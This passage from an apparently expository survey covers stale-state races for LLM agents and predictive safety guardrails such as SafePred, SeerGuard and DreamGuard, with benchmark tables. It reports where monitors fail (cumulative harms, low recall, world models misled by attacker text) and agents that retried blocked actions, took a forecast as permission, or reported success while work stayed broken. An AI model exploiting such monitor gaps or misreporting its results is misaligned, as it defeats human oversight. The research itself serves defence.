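HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns that if engineers create a plan with one set of credentials and apply it with another, Terraform can't automatically detect whether both give access to the same resources. The guide recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time, approving plans promptly, and preventing anyone from changing the infrastructure by any other route. The last measure is probably the most effective, because it makes the assumption that the environment stays unchanged true for everything the team controls.

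### Checking again, version numbers and conditions

The simplest remedy is to check again immediately before acting. In the bank example, the agent would read the balance a second time, find $450 and cancel the payment. The bank only has to provide an up-to-date balance, but another debit could still arrive between the second reading and the payment.

A version number closes that remaining gap if the outside system supports it:

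1. The agent reads the balance, and the bank's reply includes the record's version, say 17.
2. The direct debit changes the record, and the version becomes 18.
3. The agent asks the bank to pay $300 only if the version is still 17.
4. The bank compares the versions and refuses.

The bank has to compare the versions and make the payment as one indivisible operation, so that no other change can happen in between. Several widely used systems offer this, including Kubernetes, which manages programs running across many servers, and Amazon's DynamoDB database. HTTP, the web's protocol, has an equivalent called If-Match.

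A version check treats every change to the record it covers as dangerous, so the bank would refuse the payment even if somebody had just deposited $50. The agent can avoid this false alarm by asking the bank to pay $300 only if the balance is at least $500. The bank still has to test the condition and pay in one operation. A limit order works the same way, since the broker buys a share only if the price is no higher than the customer's limit.

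In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They tested 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting an unused file or granting somebody access, and usually changed the database at the worst possible moment. Only some of these changes made the operation unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe operations, share of all runs | Harmless changes that blocked the operation |
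|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check again, then act separately | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version number | 0% | 80% |
| Condition tested as part of the operation | 0% | 0% |
| Record locked during check and action | 0% | 0% |

Checking again did not help here because the researchers placed every change after the second check. When changes arrived at random instead, acting without a check was unsafe in up to 66 percent of attempts, and checking again reduced this to at most 0.2 percent. A second check is therefore worth having when nothing better is available. However, the database was on the same machine, and the remaining gap between check and action would be longer over the internet.

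Safety also depends on whether the language model or the surrounding software records the version number. When the model copied the number into the request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe operation, compared with none when the software recorded it. One small model, Phi-4-mini, often wrote a different number from the one it had received, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version.

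Refusing an unsafe operation helps only if the agent responds sensibly. The researchers blocked operations that had become unsafe and recorded how often the models tried again. Models retried 48 percent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and then read a possibly outdated copy, but 1.6 percent of the time when they were given the current value and the name of the failed condition.

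### Changes outside the checked record

A condition covers only the dangers its writers thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions left out, such as a new job that needs a file the agent is about to delete, and the conditions missed all five. The version check caught three because those changes altered the record it tracked, but it missed two where the change was in another table. Adding the missing fact to the condition didn't fully solve the file problem, since a new job could register at the same moment as the deletion. The expanded condition worked only when registration and deletion both had to lock the same record first.

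Permissions are often stored in a separate system from the database where the agent acts. When an agent checked its permission in that system and then acted in the database, 9.1 percent of runs were unsafe because somebody had withdrawn the permission between the check and the action.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler failure involving two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software, and began by listing the services. The other had to make a trial copy of one of those services. It read the service's version 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, the first agent repaired the three faulty services on its list. The copy wasn't on the list, so it stayed faulty, but both agents reported success.

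A second check immediately before each action would not have prevented this. The original service was still faulty when the other agent copied it, and the three services on the list had not changed when the first agent repaired them. Only a check on the whole list would have revealed the new copy.

Locking everything an agent reads until it finishes can hold up other agents, because agents read widely and may work for minutes or hours. In tests by Lyu and colleagues with agents competing for the same resources, locking made the work only 4 percent faster than running the agents one after another, partly because they often ended up waiting for each other. Letting the agents run freely and restarting any whose data had changed since they read it was 7 percent slower than running them in turn. Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials succeeded.

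One system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent's model decides whether the change matters. This was 40 percent faster than running the agents one at a time, with almost the same success rate. Safety then depends on the model correctly judging whether each notification is relevant, which an inexpensive model failed to do in 5 percent of trials.

### Reversible actions

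When an agent acts on an outdated check, undoing the action can repair the damage. The undo has to be prepared before the action, which may destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, tools in the system by Lyu and colleagues save a copy of a database's contents before deleting it. Sending an email or making a payment cannot be reliably undone, so the system delays such actions until every agent earlier in the planned order has finished.

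The agent also has to determine whether its action happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes requests that time out after the outside system has received them. An agent that retries such a request may pay a bill twice. Checking the outcome first avoids this, as long as the outside system's records are up to date.

The table shows which remedies remain when an agent uses somebody else's website and can't change how it works.

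| Remedy | Possible on an outside website? |
|---|---|
| Check again before acting | Yes, but a short gap remains |
| Refuse if the version has changed | Only if the site accepts version numbers with requests |
| Test a condition as part of the action | Only if the site offers it, as with a limit order |
| Lock the state while deciding | Usually not |
| Undo the action | Only if the site allows it, for example with a cancellation period |

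Browsers can't freeze a page for an agent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future browsers could accept a click together with a condition, such as that the intended button is still at the expected position, and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds. This would prevent clicks on the wrong button, but it would not detect a change on the server that the page hasn't displayed yet.

### Why a pedestrian is different

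A database can reject an operation if a record has changed since the agent checked it, whereas a car can't make its movement conditional on a pedestrian staying still. Unlike a moving car, a software agent can also usually cancel and start again, unless something like a one-time password expires in the meantime.

A monitor for a physical system can allow for an old measurement by widening its safety margin, because physics limits how quickly the system can change. A pedestrian, for example, can move only a few meters in a second. But a single transaction can take a bank balance from $600 to zero, so no reasonable margin makes an old reading safe. A guardrail that forecasts the consequences of an agent's action has the same problem if its forecast starts from an old reading.

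## Guardrails that forecast what a software agent's action will do

Some of the harm a software agent causes appears long after the action. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent setting up a Python project on a computer with the wrong version of Python. The agent changes the version that the operating system uses. The project runs, but the package manager and other services needed the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A check based only on whether a command looks dangerous would probably allow the change. A predictive guardrail might catch the problem because it forecasts an action's consequences before allowing it.

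### From a proposed action to a decision

Most predictive guardrails follow roughly the same steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a click or a command.
2. A language model acts as the world model. It receives the task, the current screen or tool results, the agent's recent steps, a list of safety rules and the proposed action. It then describes in words what the action will change immediately and what trouble it might cause later.
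3. The guardrail compares this forecast with the safety rules and produces a risk score or a verdict.
4. If the risk is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail either stops the task or sends the forecast back to the agent and asks for a different action, which it checks in the same way.

Such a guardrail resembles a Simplex system, with the agent as the unverified controller, but there is usually no verified backup controller, so the guardrail refuses the action instead. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) points out that refusing is not always safe. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave both copies incomplete. The paper proposes using control theory to steer the agent towards a safer action.

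The world model is also a simplification that assumes normal conditions, because it relies on what a language model has learned about how computers usually behave. Unlike the outputs of the learned models for robots described earlier, its forecasts are text that people can read, but they can still be wrong.

SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate desktop computers and websites. Its world model describes the later consequences of a proposed action directly from the current state, because errors would build up if it simulated the future one step at a time. If every proposed action is too risky, SafePred gives the agent specific advice and has it revise its plan for the whole task.

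### SafePred on computers and SeerGuard on phones

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from the WASP benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. All the WASP tasks and some of the OS-Harm tasks contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted where the agent will read them. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules and the percentage it completed.

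| Protection | OS-Harm: followed rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard, which checks only the current action | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred did best on every measure. The agent completed more tasks with it than without it, probably because the advice and revised plans also helped with the tasks. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (units of text that a language model processes) and tripled the running time.

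There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The unprotected agent already followed the rules in 41 of them, and with SafePred it followed them in all 44, an improvement of three tasks. The general safety prompt also achieved 44 out of 44, but the agent completed only one task with it. The reported completion rate of 35.0 percent for SafePred on this subset must be a mistake, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks lack delayed and cumulative harms.

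*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate phone apps. It first screens the user's instruction and refuses it if it is openly malicious. It then checks each action by predicting the next screen in words and labelling the action safe or unsafe. If it labels an action unsafe, the task ends.

One forecasting guardrail was tested on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk tasks and 100 low-risk ones. Only 14 of the high-risk tasks have an instruction that is dangerous in itself, such as sending somebody a death threat. The instructions for the other 136 sound harmless, and the danger depends on what the agent finds on the phone. In one task, the agent opens a post that contains an instruction to buy shares.

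Yu and colleagues report weighted error scores, such as 0.8 times the share of high-risk tasks completed plus 0.2 times the share of low-risk tasks refused. SeerGuard cut that score by more than half for all three agents. The paper gives scores for several weights, so readers can estimate the underlying rates.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
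|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented around two-thirds of the harmful completions, but it also stopped the two stronger agents from completing about a quarter of the low-risk tasks. Whether it is worth using depends on how often real users' tasks are dangerous.

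A separate test used 102 dangerous and 102 safe recordings of phone agents. SeerGuard's model caught 79 percent of the dangerous ones but, judging by its precision, also flagged about 40 percent of the safe ones. It correctly answered 76 percent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83 percent for people. A related model, which other researchers had trained only to predict screens, answered 71 percent correctly. It caught just 51 percent of the dangerous recordings, while the general-purpose model it started from had caught 64 percent, so learning to predict screens didn't teach it which outcomes are dangerous.

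### Evidence that the forecast itself helps

SafePred and SeerGuard combine a forecast with safety rules, training or replanning, so comparing them with an unprotected agent doesn't show what the forecast contributes. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it compares a guard model with and without forecasting. The full guard is trained to summarise what will probably happen next and then judge whether the agent should continue. On LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, the unsafe outcome occurred in 84.2 percent of cases without a guard, 21.1 percent with the guard that didn't forecast, and 7.5 percent with the full guard.

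SafePred did much worse when Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested it in *DreamGuard*. They used SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps before the agent breaks a rule. SafePred flagged 37.0 percent of the unsafe runs and 44.4 percent of the safe ones, which is worse than flagging runs at random. It took about 8 seconds per check, and 19 seconds on another benchmark. However, Lin and colleagues were comparing it with their own competing system, and judging by the percentages, the test probably included only 27 runs of each kind. The result suggests that SafePred's performance depends heavily on the setting, but it doesn't refute the original result.

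### Advice and blocking compared

In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined each stage between making a forecast and acting on it. They compared three arrangements:

- No forecast, so the agent acts on its own judgement.
- Advice, where the agent can consult a world model but doesn't have to, and can ignore what it learns.
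- Blocking, where the guardrail checks actions before they happen and sends risky ones back for revision.

In the main comparison, each of four models served as both agent and world model. One set of tasks was office workflows, such as filing a compliance report. Safety on these tasks is scored from 0 to 100, and the score falls when the agent breaks rules about tools, resources or information flow. The other set was simulated household tasks, where the measure is confirmed safe success, the percentage of tasks the agent completed with safety confirmed.

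| Agent | Workflow safety: none / advice / blocking | Household safe success: none / advice / blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 73.40 / 85.10 | 22.98% / 24.22% / 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 70.12 / 72.20 | 20.38% / 20.00% / 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 62.54 / 74.50 | 28.29% / 28.86% / 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 / 75.12 / 78.29 | 27.50% / 22.00% / 26.00% |

On workflows, blocking improved the safety score of all four agents but lowered task completion for three of them. GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest drop, from 85.69 to 77.26. On household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly benefited from blocking.

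Some of these differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, although the presence of the extra tool might have. The 7-point fall for GLM-5.3-Flash under blocking is only a little larger, so it is weak evidence that blocking did harm. Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of almost 13 points is more convincing.

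The workflow scores seem more stable. Three sets of runs without forecasts gave Qwen3.5-27B scores of 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79, a spread of about 2 points. The blocking gains of 6 to 10 points for three of the agents are much larger than that spread, but Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of less than 3 points is not.

Advice also seems to have made Qwen3.5-27B less safe on workflows. Its score fell by 3.4 points with its own forecasts, 4.8 with forecasts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.9 with forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash. Scores may have fallen because agents took a forecast of no risk as permission. In one case, an agent prepared a compliance filing, and the world model predicted no violations. The agent cited this prediction and submitted the filing, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

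Blocking raised average token use per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 on workflows, a factor of 6.3, and from about 45,000 to 141,000 on household tasks, a factor of 3.2.

### High accuracy with many missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models purely as forecasters, using recorded runs. Each model predicted whether the next action or a specific later one would be risky. Several models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions.

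This can happen because most actions are safe, as with the invented monitor that missed four out of five dangers. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are risky. The table compares two invented forecasters with one that predicts that every action is safe.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Always predicts "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions caught, out of 20 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 980 safe actions | 5 | 40 | 0 |
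| Accuracy (all correct predictions) | 98.0% | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| Recall (risky actions caught) | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Precision (correct alarms) | 50% | 31% | No alarms |

Forecaster A is more accurate than B, but it misses 15 risky actions, while B misses two. If a missed risk is much worse than a false alarm, choosing between them by accuracy would be a mistake.

Forecaster B also raises a false alarm on about 4 percent of safe actions. If these errors are independent, it will interrupt 56 percent of tasks that consist of 20 safe actions. Users might accept the interruptions if the agent can revise the action in a few seconds, but not if every alarm ends the task.

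For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. The tests went up to the sixth action in workflows and the third in household tasks. However, one model, Qwen-AgentWorld, kept its recall fairly steady when it predicted later risks directly. Giving the models the full safety rules for a task could improve recall but did not always improve accuracy.

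Forecasting the sixth action is difficult partly because the model must also predict the agent's actions before it. If the agent takes a safer route, a warning counts as a false alarm. A guardrail that checks every action can also check the sixth action again just before it happens. Poor recall at longer horizons matters most when an earlier action has already made the harm unavoidable, as when a machine has left its recoverable set.

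### When the forecast is wrong

Replacing a guardrail's forecasts with correct ones can show how much damage the wrong forecasts do. Zhao and colleagues did this on workflows by running each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and giving the guardrail the actual result instead of a prediction.

| Agent | Safety: forecast → sandbox | Completion: forecast → sandbox |
|---|---|---|
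| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 → 84.7 | 82.4 → 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 → 73.8 | 77.3 → 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 → 82.4 | 88.2 → 89.7 |

Gemini-3.7-Flash became about 10 points safer, so wrong forecasts were probably a large part of its problem. The other two did not improve, so better predictions of the next step would not have helped them much. However, the sandbox tests only the next action and can detect only violations that the available checks cover.

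Xiong and colleagues also gave their guard the true continuation of each run, which no real guardrail could have. The rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 7.5 to 5.3 percent on LPS-Bench, from 5.4 to 4.1 percent on a second benchmark, and from 8.8 to 6.3 percent on a third. Access to the true future therefore removed only about 24 to 29 percent of the remaining failures, and the guard still failed in the other cases despite having the correct future.

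### When a correct forecast goes unused

An agent may never ask for a forecast. When advice was available, the four agents consulted the world model in 25 to 47 percent of workflow tasks but in at most 16 percent of household tasks. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found similarly low use in games and robot tasks, although their simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Most of the models tested did slightly worse on average with access to the simulator. Those models are now old, and the tests measured task success rather than safety, but the more recent results on household tasks are similar.

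Agents that receive a forecast may not use its content. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the forecasts in the blocking arrangement. In one version, the guardrail kept its original verdict on each action but sent the agent irrelevant text instead of an explanation. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern, but Gemini-3.7-Flash scored lower on both measures.

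Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents don't faithfully use the content of forecasts. This conclusion is only partly justified, because the original verdict still blocked risky actions. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, a simpler reading is that blocking provided most of the safety, while the explanation helped the agent find another way to finish the task.

Another version reversed the guardrail's verdicts, so that it blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Because most actions are safe, a reversed guardrail blocks nearly everything, which leaves the agent few chances to break rules. A high safety score is therefore meaningful only alongside the completion score.

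The guardrail can also forecast a hazard correctly and still allow the action. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, and the forecast again included the live strip, but the world model gave the action a risk of only 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water, and the task failed its safety check.

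### When the alarm is right but the correction does harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied ordinary task failures, where a monitor predicts that an agent is about to fail and either warns it or undoes its last action. The resulting change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d

where p is the share of tasks the agent would have failed, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins.

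In a 50-task pilot in a simulated household, one agent failed 89 percent of tasks. The intervention turned 12 percent of those failures into successes and 56 percent of the successes into failures. These rates imply a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the agent's success rate. The largest significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points. If the intervention had the same effects on an agent that succeeded half the time, that agent's success rate would fall by 22 points.

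Given one failing run and one successful run, their predictor would rate the failing run as more likely to fail about 94 percent of the time. Yet it lowered one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark by about 26 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would raise success by only 4 to 8 points, because agents handle interruptions badly. The formula helps explain why blocking often reduced task completion in the November study, although a safety guardrail can justify some lost tasks if it prevents something serious.

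*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. A predictor can score well just by recognising difficult tasks, but stopping a run and trying again doesn't make those tasks easier.

### Harm from several acceptable steps

Some harms result from a series of steps that each look routine. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link for sharing. Together, these steps publish a confidential document. A forecast for the last step could be accurate ("anyone with the link will be able to open this folder") and still miss the harm if the guardrail no longer has a record of where the file came from. In tests, SafePred's world model received at most the last seven steps. If the agent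 had moved the file ten steps earlier, the guardrail could recognise the danger only if the current screen or the plan revealed the file's origin.

Xiong and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve secrets. An agent sets up a graphics program that works only with an older driver. Later, for a different task, it plans to install a newer driver on the same machine. The update is sensible on its own, but it would break the graphics program.

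Small risks can also add up. If each of ten actions has an independent 5 percent chance of causing harm, none would exceed a threshold of 0.7, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 40 percent.

DreamGuard uses a small neural network that updates a summary of the run so far at each step. It produces one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up, and combines the second with its recent values so that several weak signs can together trigger an alarm. On SafetyDrift, it caught 96.3 percent of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7 percent of the safe ones. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds because DreamGuard doesn't generate text.

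For those results, Lin and colleagues trained and tested the guardrail on different runs from the same benchmark. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74 to 77 percent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10 to 29 percent of safe ones. Those benchmarks mostly involve immediate dangers, so they don't show how well it would detect unfamiliar kinds of gradual harm.

### From benchmarks to deployed agents

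Dangerous tasks are probably far more common in these benchmarks than in everyday use. In MobileSafetyBench, 60 percent of tasks are high-risk. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard prevented about 37 harmful completions there and caused 21 extra refusals of low-risk tasks. If only one task in 1,000 were high-risk and the rates stayed the same, SeerGuard would cause about 850 extra refusals of low-risk tasks for every harmful completion it prevented. Users, like pilots, might then turn it off. The share of dangerous tasks in everyday use is unknown, as is the false-alarm rate on everyday tasks.

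OS-Harm and WASP published their planted instructions in 2025, before SafePred existed, so their attacks are also easier to catch than ones designed to fool it. An attacker who knew about the guardrail could write text to mislead its world model as well as the agent, for example by describing a harmful button as harmless.

A slow guardrail also gives the page or account more time to change before the agent acts, a risk that these scores don't isolate.

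On OS-Harm, a language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules and whether it had completed the task. Such a judge may miss the same subtle consequences that the world model misses, and the benchmark would then record a missed failure as a success.

Delayed harm is the hardest to test for, because an evaluation normally ends when the task does. In the Python example, the project runs and the agent reports success. The broken package manager may go unnoticed until someone tries to install an update weeks later.
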